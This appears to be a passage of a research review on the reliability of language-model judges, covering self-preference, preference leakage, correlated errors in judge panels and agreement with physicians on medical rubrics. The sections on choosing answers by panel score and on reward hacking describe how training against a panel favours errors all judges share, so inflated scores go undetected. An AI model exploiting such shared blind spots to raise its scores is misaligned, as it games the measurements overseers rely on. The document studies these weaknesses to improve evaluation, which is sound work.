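If judges prefer their own answers because of writing style, the preference should disappear when the models don't write the text. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each pick 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200 prewritten sentences. The selections differed enough that a simple classifier could identify which model had made one about half the time, compared with one time in ten by chance. But judges that rated the selections blind showed no general preference for their own, after the researchers controlled for quality and excluded two judges that barely distinguished between selections. On each of the four qualities they rated, those two gave one of two adjacent scores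 at least 81% of the time.

Labels alone then brought a bias back. Judges gave a selection an average of about 4.9 out of 7 when it was labelled "your own selection" and 4.5 when it was labelled "another language model", regardless of who had made it. This seems to conflict with Ansari and colleagues' finding that names slightly weaken self-preference. The difference may arise because judges don't connect a product name such as GPT-5.6 Sol with themselves, whereas "your own" is explicit.

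Similarity between models may matter more than family names. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured it on multiple-choice questions with

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option when each samples from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is the same quantity for two unrelated models of equal accuracy. If a question has four options and both models give the right one a probability of 70%, two unrelated models with that accuracy would both be right 49% of the time and choose the same wrong option 3% of the time, so expected agreement is 0.52. If observed agreement is 0.64, the similarity is (0.64 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or 0.25.

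Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models to the same questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this reflects accuracy, since capable models resemble one another, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the small Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. A judge can produce this pattern simply by making the same mistakes as the model it marks, even if the two come from different developers.

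### Preference leakage

A model can also acquire a judge's style by training on text the judge wrote. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a small student model on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged comparisons between the students. For each pair of students, the leakage score measures how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the two teachers, as a percentage of that average, and then takes the mean for the two students. For example, a student that wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the other student's teacher averages 50%, so its excess is 10/50, or 20%.

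With Mistral-7B as the student, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%. It shrank as the judge became more distant from the teacher or the student learned in a less direct way:

| Relation or training method | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Judge and teacher are the same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher is itself a model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Judge is a close relative of the teacher, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o | 8.9% |
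| Judge is an older relative, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo for GPT-4o | 2.8% |
| Student learns from the judge's choices between answers, not from its text | 5.2% |
| Student only sees four of the teacher's answers as examples in its prompt | −2.7% |

The last two rows again use the teacher as judge. For GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero. That could mean that neither teacher passed on its tastes. It could also mean that GPT-4o and Llama have the same tastes and both favour both students, because the score only measures differences between two judges.

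In most tests, the judges did no better than chance at recognising their students' answers. A small text classifier identified which of three students wrote an answer 82.4% of the time, so the answers did carry traces of the teachers. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the format had nearly the same effect, while changing only the wording reduced the score to 11.2%.

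### Choosing a judge for a trained policy

A policy trained on a judge's text is therefore likely to get higher scores from that judge and, to a lesser degree, from its close relatives. MedSonor ran this risk with GPT-5.4. Training on a judge's scores should pass on less of its style, given the 5.2% for students that learned from choices. But that experiment used a single training stage on a fixed set of comparisons, whereas reinforcement learning uses the judge's scores on new answers at every step, so it may pass on more.

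The starting model also affects how far a judge's family bias distorts a measured gain. If a judge favours one family by a fixed amount, the bias cancels when scores from before and after training are compared, unless training has moved the model's style from one family towards another. For example, if a Qwen model is trained with an OpenAI judge, its answers may come to resemble OpenAI's more and Qwen's less. Another OpenAI judge may then overstate the gain, and a Qwen judge may understate it. The safest outside judge has no link to the starting model, the training judge or the source of the training data, but a developer can't always be sure of finding one because most companies don't disclose whose text their models learned from.

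Including judges related to the training judge can help reveal this bias. If the related judges show a gain of 20 points and several unrelated judges show about 12, the policy has probably learned to produce some features that this model family scores highly, although judges that differ in accuracy could also disagree by that much. The developer can then have an unrelated model rewrite the answers from both versions of the policy in one neutral style and score them again. If the gap between related and unrelated judges disappears, style was the likely cause. For medical answers, someone would also have to check that the rewriting had not changed a dose or dropped a warning.

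## What can a panel of judges show when its members share errors?

Developers who distrust any single judge often use a panel of models from several companies and take the majority vote or average score. The reasoning goes back to a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. If jurors vote independently and each has the same chance, above one half, of being right, a larger jury is more likely to reach the correct verdict by majority, and its accuracy approaches certainty as it grows. For example, if each juror is right 70% of the time, a jury of three is right 78% of the time and a jury of nine 90% of the time. If each juror is wrong more often than right, adding jurors makes the majority less likely to be right.

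Jurors vote independently when a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another more likely in the same case. Language models that learned from much of the same text probably don't meet this condition. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, describe a similar problem in courtrooms, where jurors respond to shared evidence rather than directly to the facts. If that evidence points to the wrong person, adding jurors makes a wrongful conviction more likely.

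Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, see a fundamental tension between Condorcet's two conditions, that jurors are independent and that each is more likely to be right than wrong. Looking at a single case and holding fixed everything the jurors have in common may make them independent, but if what they have in common is misleading, each juror is then more likely to be wrong than right.

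### The effective number of judges

Real panels fall somewhere between k independent judges and one judge repeated k times. A formula from survey statistics gives their place on that range. Suppose that each judge's score has an error with variance σ², and that the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The variance of the panel's average error is then

[kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ²] ÷ k² = σ² × [1 + (k − 1)r] ÷ k

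The term kσ² comes from the judges' separate variances and the other term from the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of judges. For m fully independent judges, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective number of judges = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r]

The effective number of judges is k when r = 0 and 1 when r = 1. If some pairs of judges are more correlated than others, r is the mean correlation over all pairs. As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so a panel with a mean correlation of 0.5 never has more than two effective judges, however large it is.

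Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a mean correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine judges. The panel was therefore worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 judges. At the same correlation, other panel sizes would give:

| Judges | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 32 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number | 1 | 1.68 | 1.95 | 2.18 | 2.44 | 2.56 |

The formula describes how much an average varies, so it doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote. The mean correlation between pairs of judges can also hide how often all the judges are wrong at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 models whose errors had a mean correlation of 0.464. A standard statistical model with that correlation predicted that all 15 would be wrong on 0.11% of questions, but they were all wrong on 3.3%.

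### Nine judges and 100 people

Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families: two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. The judges labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets in ChaosNLI, a collection where 100 people had labelled every item. Kohli counted the most common human label as correct. In two of the datasets, the task was natural language inference, or deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, the judges chose the better of two explanations for what happened.

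To estimate what independent judges would have achieved, Kohli recorded how often each judge confused each label with each of the others, separately for items on which people disagreed little, moderately or a lot. A simulation then drew the nine votes independently at those rates.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the panel's majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
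| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Simulated accuracy of independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Shortfall, in percentage points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 |

The nine judges all gave the same label on 319 of the MNLI items, and that label was right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. If judges of the same accuracy made independent errors, their unanimous verdicts would be right about 99.98% of the time. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, though not always with the same label. With independent errors, we would expect fewer than one such item.

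The panel may not have been wrong on all 51 items. Of these, 36 were in the third of the sample on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. But contested items don't explain the whole result, because the effective number rose only to 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

A hard item can also mislead judges that have nothing else in common. Kohli estimated that ten human labels per item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, so difficulty alone accounts for some of the lost independence, and the models lost considerably more. The simulation sorts items into only three broad difficulty groups. With ten groups, difficulty explained 13.5% of the MNLI shortfall instead of 6.8%, and a better measure of difficulty might explain more. A developer who relies on a unanimous verdict has the same problem whether the cause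 is difficulty or shared training.

The effective number barely changed when Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels or made the judges' sampling more random. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. On RewardBench, it was 1.99. Judges there choose the better of two answers to a prompt, which is closer to grading dialogue.

### Weighting the votes

If judges differ in quality, a weighted vote might recover some of the lost accuracy. Kohli tried the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement without using correct answers. On MNLI it lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7%. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy, which requires correct answers, gave 72.2%. Across the three datasets and RewardBench, neither method closed more than 11% of the shortfall. Weights that also accounted for the correlations closed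 21% of the shortfall on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

Weights only change how much each judge's vote counts, so they could not help on the 51 MNLI items where no judge voted for the correct label. On some other items, only a minority of judges were correct. No judge was right on more than 71.8% of items, so no fixed set of weights could reliably favor the correct minority.

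Removing a judge sometimes helped more than reweighting. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's MNLI accuracy by 1.3 points, and six of the nine possible removals raised it at least slightly. Condorcet's theorem rules out such gains for equally good independent voters, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* mentions rival theorems in which a small group is optimal.

### Shared mistakes across developers

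*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of far more models. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random picks among the wrong options would have matched 33% of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

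Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest. Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, as did more accurate models, even after controlling for company. Mistakes in the answer key could produce some of this agreement among accurate models, since two models that both gave the right answer would appear to share an error.

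One model then acted as judge, using its own answers as the key for marking the others. It overrated weaker models because it credited wrong answers that matched its own, and it underrated stronger ones because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong. An outside judge with this problem could understate a policy's progress once the policy became better than the judge.

Choosing judges from different companies helps only a little. In Kohli's MNLI data, the errors of judges from one family had a correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for judges from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o's errors had a correlation of 0.59 with Claude's and 0.52 with Gemini's. Mahmoud and colleagues took their three outside judges from the same three developers. If the newer models' errors have the same average correlation,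 0.57, when they mark medical rubrics, that panel is equivalent to 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.57), or 1.4, independent judges. The task and the models differ, so this estimate is only a reason for caution about unanimous verdicts.

Even when a judge from another family does make different mistakes, the practical gain can be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged whether claims were true. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, then the share of false claims that both accept is

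p₁p₂ + r × √[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Suppose that two judges each accept 20% of false claims and that the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.36. Both will then accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering r to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but lowering both error rates to 15% instead reduces it to 6.8%. With one method of reading truth judgements from models' internal activations, pairing models from different families also lowered r from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another method it didn't fall at all. A developer may therefore gain more from a more accurate second judge than from one from a different model family.

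### Thirty-two judges

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the measurement with 32 mostly newer models from ten developers. On the same three tasks, the panel was worth 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 independent judges, slightly less than Kohli's panel of nine was worth. The formula implies mean correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.48, compared with 0.39, 0.35 and 0.33 for the nine. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that better models share more mistakes. However, the panel included several versions of models from most of the developers, which could also have raised the average correlation.

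Li and colleagues argue that counting errors against one correct label discards useful information. If people split 60%, 30% and 10% over three labels, a panel can be informative by splitting the same way. The panel did better by this standard. Its vote shares were as close to the human shares as those of 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 randomly chosen people. Adding any number of similar judges would raise these figures only to about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. In a separate test on toxic comments, a different panel of 32 judges matched the human shares about as well as 1.5 people.

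Choosing better members helped more than adding members. For panels of five and seven, Li and colleagues started with the most accurate models and replaced at most two of them. In all eight combinations of dataset and panel size, they found a replacement that raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and a measure of how varied the judges' errors were by 25% to 56%. On MNLI, for example, the accuracy of the five-judge panel rose from 73.3% to 74.1%. The models they removed ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy and the replacements between 15th and last, but the stronger models had been making the same mistakes as one another.

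The accuracy gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues used the same 1,000 items to choose each panel from thousands of candidates and to measure its accuracy. Developers also need trusted labels to use the method, since they can't otherwise find out which strong judges are redundant.

### When a panel beats a single judge

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), the paper that made panels popular, seems to support the opposite conclusion. It compared GPT-4 with a panel of three smaller models: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The judges decided whether an answer matched a reference answer, and the table shows their agreement with human annotators, measured by kappa (1 is perfect).

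| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Average of the three panel members | 0.736 | 0.885 | 0.840 |
| Best panel member | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

Kohli reconciles the results by noting that a panel naturally beats its average member, because voting removes individual quirks, but need not beat its best one. This explains the HotpotQA result, where Haiku alone did better than the panel. On the other two datasets the panel very slightly beat its best member, possibly because the three members were about equally good, so the vote didn't dilute one strong judge with several weak ones. Comparing an answer with a reference may also produce fewer shared mistakes than deciding what a sentence implies. GPT-4's poor performance was partly due to the prompt. Its agreement on Natural Questions rose from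 0.627 to 0.725 when Verga and colleagues told it not to overthink.

A panel with a low effective number of independent judges can still outperform every member by enough to be worth using. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels product descriptions for online shops, combined 21 judge configurations whose errors had a mean correlation of 0.36. The panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, but it outperformed each of the 21 configurations.

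When a panel has a low effective number of judges, adding more of the same kind helps little, but the panel can still be useful. It also protects a developer who doesn't know which judge is best from relying on a poor one. In Kohli's MNLI data, the panel was 72.0% accurate, while an unlucky choice of a single judge would have given 64.4%.

### Rubrics and dialogue

Most of these measurements come from language inference or short factual questions, where every item has a fixed set of labels, so results for medical dialogue may differ. The closest evidence is in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026). The paper compares inexpensive judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with Jev and Decider, two classifiers that give a probability for each permitted verdict without explanation. It uses human-graded items from seven benchmarks, including HealthBench and several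 dialogue collections.

The judges often made the same errors despite their different designs. When Jev was most confident and wrong on criteria with a rating scale, the language models gave the same wrong rating 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected from their usual error patterns. For Decider, the rate was 86.5% on rating scales, compared with an expected 47.9%, and 44.4% on HealthBench, compared with an expected 24.8%. Pooling the judges' verdicts never clearly improved on the most accurate single judge.

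Some of this agreement may reflect uncertain human labels. Among items rated by several people, the raters disagreed with one another on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. The HealthBench items also used only the benchmark's general consensus criteria, not those written for individual conversations.

A smaller medical study, *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), found leniency shared by several judges. Four judges and several clinicians decided whether answers dealt properly with missing information. The strictest independent clinician approved 52% of 50 answers, and the four judges each approved 14 to 32 percentage points more. The difference was weaker when the judges were compared with the most lenient clinician, so it partly depends on whose standard counts as correct.

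Yes-or-no criteria also make mistaken agreement more likely, because two judges that are both wrong must give the same verdict. When the answer is a number, judges can be wrong in many different ways, so unanimity is better evidence that they are right. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families never agreed unanimously on a wrong answer to any of 530 mathematics problems. On 198 hard science questions, they agreed unanimously on an answer that was marked wrong six times. Two of those answers were correct, but the grading program had misread their format. In the other four cases, the models had made the same false assumption.

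### Why the panel's scores can't reveal a shared error

All these studies could count shared errors because they had human labels or an answer key. A developer who has only the judges' scores cannot count them this way. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why by splitting each judge's error on an answer into two parts. The shared part is the average error of all the judges on that answer, and the rest is the judge's difference from that average. These differences add up to zero across the judges, so averaging the scores cancels them and leaves only the shared part.

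In an invented pair of answers to the headache question, B hedges its diagnosis, while C states a false certainty and ends with the empty sentence about warning signs.

| Answer | True quality | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.60 | +0.30 |

The judges nearly agree about C, yet their average is twice its true quality. Their average for B is exactly right, although they disagree more about it. A developer who treats disagreement as a warning sign would therefore check B rather than C.

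Looking harder at the scores doesn't solve this, as a short proof shows:

1. Each judge's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus that judge's error.
2. Choose any amount h for each answer. In the example, let h be 0.30 for C and 0 for B.
3. Imagine a second world in which the true quality of each answer is higher by h and every judge's error is lower by h.
4. The two changes cancel, so every judge gives every answer the same score in both worlds.
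5. Any average, measure of disagreement or other statistic that the developer calculates from the scores is therefore also the same in both worlds. But the shared errors differ by h.

In the first world, C's last sentence is worthless and all three judges overrate it. In the second, the sentence really is worth 0.30 and their average is exactly right. The table's scores fit both, and so would the scores of a hundred more judges that behaved alike. To choose between the two worlds, the developer needs an anchor, which is evidence about quality from outside the panel, or some assumption about how the judges err. (The formal version requires h to average zero over the policy's possible answers, because adding the same amount to every answer wouldn't change which one wins.)

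Logical consistency checks can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one had to be true, such as "61 is below 72" and "61 is above 72". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error, whichever claim is false. In a rubric, the pair might be "the answer lists specific warning signs" and "the answer lists no specific warning signs".

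The check finds only some of the errors. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false, and contradictions proved an error in only 2% to 11%. If two judges both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent. A judge that credits C's empty sentence would probably also deny that C lists no warning signs, so the check would miss this fault.

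### One reference judge or two anchors

Many developers use a stronger judge as the reference and count any departure from its score as an error. The reference makes mistakes too. If its score is the true quality plus an error n, each panel judge's measured error is its real error minus n. Because n is the same for every judge, the judges appear to share a mistake that comes from the reference.

Error in the reference can make a good panel look poor. If nine independent judges each have an error variance of 1, and the reference has its own independent error with a variance of 0.64, each judge's measured error has a variance of 1.64. Any two judges' measured errors have a covariance of 0.64, and so a correlation of 0.39. The panel then appears equivalent to 2.2 independent judges rather than nine.

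The comparison can also understate the shared error. If the reference has the same fault as the panel, it too gives C a score of 0.60, and the comparison doesn't detect the shared error of 0.30. A gap between the panel and one stronger judge can therefore be too large or too small, and we can't tell which from the gap alone.

Afrin and Shihab show that two anchors can remove the first distortion. Let the anchors' errors be n₁ and n₂, and let e₁ and e₂ be the real errors of two panel judges. The developer measures one judge against the first anchor and the other judge against the second. The covariance of the measured errors is

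Cov(e₁ − n₁, e₂ − n₂) = Cov(e₁, e₂) − Cov(e₁, n₂) − Cov(n₁, e₂) + Cov(n₁, n₂)

If the anchors' errors are unrelated to each other and to the judges' errors, the last three terms are zero and only the covariance the developer wants remains, even if both anchors are imprecise. But if both anchors are language models with the same weakness, the last term isn't zero and the distortion returns. If either anchor shares the panel's fault, the two middle terms can hide that fault again. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact check and a judge from outside the panel. Medical dialogue rarely allows an exact check, so physicians would usually have to serve as one of the anchors.

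Afrin and Shihab's own data show how hard it is to find two suitable models. Two anchor judges from different families ranked answers to mathematics problems fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.42. On open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21, so the judges tended to prefer opposite answers. The method also needs a lot of data. With 80 pairs of answers, the allowance for sampling error was about 36 times the typical variance estimate, and Afrin and Shihab calculate that a useful guarantee would take roughly 100,000 pairs.

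An anchor helps most if it can overrule the panel. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, replaced one vote in panels that judged computer code with the result of running the code's tests. The effective number of judges hardly changed, but accuracy rose by 10 to 23 percentage points on decisions that the panel had made by a single vote. It didn't rise on the others, since one vote can't change a wider margin. The effective number is therefore a poor measure of what a new kind of evidence contributes. Similarly, a physician with one vote among nine can never correct a unanimous mistake.

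### Choosing the best answer by panel score

Shared errors do more damage when a developer uses the panel to choose between answers, because the choice favours answers that the panel overrates. Afrin and Shihab give an upper limit for this effect. If a policy writes K answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest panel average, that average exceeds the answer's true quality by at most

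√(2v ln K)

in expectation, where v is the variance of the panel's average error and ln is the natural logarithm. The chosen answer's true quality falls short of the best available answer's by at most twice this amount.

The following figures are illustrative rather than measured. They use the correlation from Kohli's language-inference task, and their unit is the standard deviation of one judge's error.

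| Panel | v | Limit for the best of 16 answers | Limit for the best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 2.35 | 3.72 |
| Nine independent judges | 0.11 | 0.78 | 1.24 |
| Nine judges, correlation 0.391 | 0.46 | 1.59 | 2.52 |
| Unlimited judges, correlation 0.391 | 0.39 | 1.47 | 2.32 |

At this correlation, using nine judges instead of one lowers the limit by about a third. Adding more judges, however many, would lower it by at most another 0.12 for the best of 16. If the nine judges were independent, the limit would be half as high.

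The calculation assumes that all judges use the same scale, have equal error variance and have no constant bias, and that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. Kohli's correlation comes from right-or-wrong labels, and errors in rubric scores may be more or less correlated. The limit is somewhat loose. If the 16 errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, not 2.35. Using 1.77 would give 0.59 for the independent panel and 1.20 for the correlated one.

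Afrin and Shihab tested real panels of up to five reward models on mathematics problems, with 32 answers to each problem. Compared with single judges, the five together overstated the chosen answer's quality by 0.11 less on average, but they picked a correct answer only 2.8 percentage points more often. The model that generated the answers was so weak that 59% of the problems had no correct answer, which limited the possible gain. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores chose significantly better answers than the plain average.

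The limit applies to choosing among answers from a fixed policy, but reinforcement learning changes the policy. Afrin and Shihab extend the result to searches that adapt to earlier scores, but only if the judges' errors still meet the same conditions, which training may prevent. A trick that inflates one judge's score by 0.30 raises a nine-judge panel's average by about 0.03, while one that inflates all nine scores by 0.30 raises the average by 0.30. Training against the average therefore favours errors that all the judges share, so the error correlation measured on answers from before training will probably understate the correlation on later answers.

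## How far can physicians settle what judges cannot?

Physicians can catch mistakes that every judge on a panel shares. In most published studies, physicians grade on the same criteria as a judge, which tests the judge but doesn't show whether training improved a policy's answers.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of verdicts that match, but this can be high by chance if most criteria get the same verdict. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report that physicians marked 77% of criteria as met and that two physicians gave different verdicts about 22% of the time. Per 100 criteria, that is roughly:

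| | Second physician: met | Second physician: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First physician: met | 66 | 11 | 77 |
| First physician: not met | 11 | 12 | 23 |
| Total | 77 | 23 | 100 |

The two physicians agree on 78 criteria. A useless judge that marked everything as met would agree with either of them on 77.

Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

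Expected agreement is what two raters would reach if each assigned their usual share of "met" verdicts at random. Here it is 0.77 × 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.23, or 0.646, so the physicians' kappa is (0.78 − 0.646) ÷ 0.354, or 0.38, compared with 0 for the useless judge.

Macro F1 gives equal importance to the common verdict and the rare one. For each verdict,

F1 = 2 × (times both raters gave it) ÷ (times the first gave it + times the second gave it)

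and macro F1 is the average of the two values. For the physicians, F1 is 132/154, or 0.86, for "met" and 24/46, or 0.52, for "not met", so macro F1 is 0.69. The useless judge gets 0.87 and 0, which average 0.44.

### Judges compared with physicians

HealthBench's developers checked GPT-4.1's grading against 60,896 physician verdicts and found a macro F1 of 0.709. Borgohain and Mariathas report that the developers put agreement at 55% to 75%, both among physicians and between GPT-4.1 and physicians. The 78% above comes from a different calculation. Gemma-4-31B's narrow lead over physicians, 0.698 to 0.672, is also measured in macro F1 on these verdicts. The comparison is fair because Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues scored the judge and each physician against individual physicians' verdicts.

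In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) report a much larger lead for the judges. They adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japanese medical practice and tested nine judge configurations on 997 criteria. The judges' macro F1 ranged from 0.795 to 0.851, compared with 0.756 for the physicians. However, the team compared the physicians only with each other, while it compared the judges with the final verdicts reached after a review had settled the physicians' disagreements.

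The two physicians agreed on 75.6% of the criteria they both marked. If the review kept every verdict they agreed on and otherwise sided with one of them, the physicians matched the final verdicts about 88% of the time on average (75.6% plus half of the remaining 24.4%), which is at least as good as the best judge. This estimate favours the physicians because their own verdicts went into the final ones, but it leaves little evidence that the judges did better.

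A German benchmark, MedQADE, gives both kinds of comparison. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians and nine judges mark answers from five models to 3,800 questions. The physicians' average kappa was 0.612 when they were compared in pairs and 0.709 when each was compared with the consensus of the others. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the physicians' consensus. The appropriate comparison is with 0.709, which was also measured against a consensus, and it puts the judge slightly below the average physician. Comparing the judge with the pairwise figure would make it look better than a physician.

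### What agreement does not measure

A judge that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with one another may still mismeasure a model's improvement. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that a judge with 90% agreement can score a model up to 10 points too high or too low. Suppose a policy meets 50% of its criteria both before and after training. Before training, the judge wrongly marks a tenth of all criteria as unmet and reports 40%. After training, it wrongly marks a tenth of all criteria as met and reports 60%. The judge is right on 90% of verdicts both times, yet it reports a 20-point gain for a policy that has not improved.

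A French study shows a milder form of this with real answers. Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, had a physician and several judges decide whether answers from five small models were equivalent to a reference answer. Each model answered the same 100 medical questions. The published precision and recall figures imply these numbers of accepted answers:

| Model that wrote the answers | Physician | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen-80B | MedGemma-27B |
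|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37 | 22 | 33 | 38 | 65 |
| Qwen3-4B, medically fine-tuned | 15 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 20 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 35 | 10 | 26 | 29 | 48 |
| MedGemma 4B | 34 | 12 | 24 | 30 | 48 |
| Llama 13B, medically fine-tuned | 29 | 9 | 7 | 20 | 26 |
| All 500 answers | 150 | 63 | 101 | 130 | 207 |
| Agreement with the physician | – | 76.6% | 76.2% | 77.6% | 71.8% |

GPT-5.1, Gemini and Qwen-80B agreed with the physician almost equally often, yet GPT-5.1 accepted fewer than half as many answers as Qwen-80B. Rejecting every answer would have given 70% agreement, so GPT-5.1's strictness did little to lower its agreement.

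The errors also distort comparisons between models. The physician accepted only 2 more answers from Qwen3-4B than from Gemma 3 4B, but each of the four judges accepted 7 to 17 more. Cross-judge validation would have confirmed a clear lead where the physician found only a slight one. After fine-tuning, the physician accepted 22 fewer answers from Qwen3-4B, and the judges accepted 12 to 45 fewer. These figures are rough because there are only 100 answers per model and a second clinician checked just 10 of the physician's 500 verdicts.

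Qwen-80B, GPT-5.1 and MedGemma-27B all had their highest F1 for accepted answers on the same Qwen model's answers. Belmadani and colleagues suggest that Qwen-80B's result reflects a preference for its own family, but it can be explained without one, since the two judges from other families showed the same pattern.

Agreement with physicians is also weak evidence that a judge abstains when it should. In MedQADE, physicians abstained more often on questions they considered harder, while seven of the nine judges abstained in at most 0.51% of cases. Two of the strongest judges never abstained. Philipp and colleagues left abstentions out of the physicians' consensus, so if some physicians declined to judge an answer, a judge that guessed could still match the verdict of the others.

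A judge and a physician can also agree on a wrong verdict because both correctly apply a bad criterion. While adapting the HealthBench rubrics, Hisada and colleagues found one rubric that deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid advice, and another that both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping the same medicine. In a case of chest pain, the machine-translated rubric still required Brazilian emergency numbers, and none of 54 answers met that criterion. After physicians approved a version with Japan's emergency number (119), 48 of the 54 met it.

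Agreement with physicians is the weakest evidence of a judge's accuracy where physicians often disagree with one another. When Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues asked which of two answers was safer, Gemma's kappa with clinicians was 0.311, and the clinicians' kappa with one another was 0.306. Average agreement also gives little weight to rare but serious errors. In the team's audit of 60 training examples, a clinician found six with factual errors, and each of two judges caught only three of the six.

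### Why physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas found little sign in HealthBench that some physicians were simply stricter than others, a difference a developer could adjust for. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and the criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case.

Part of that remainder reflects real differences between answers rather than disagreement, because some answers meet a criterion that others fail. The variance due to disagreement is half the probability that two physicians disagree, or 0.11, which is about 61% of the total variance of 0.18.

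Few physicians are consistently strict or lenient, so many of their differences should cancel when a large group marks many answers. A single judge, however, may make the same mistake on every answer that triggers it. A judge and a physician with equal agreement scores are therefore not interchangeable for measuring a model's average quality.

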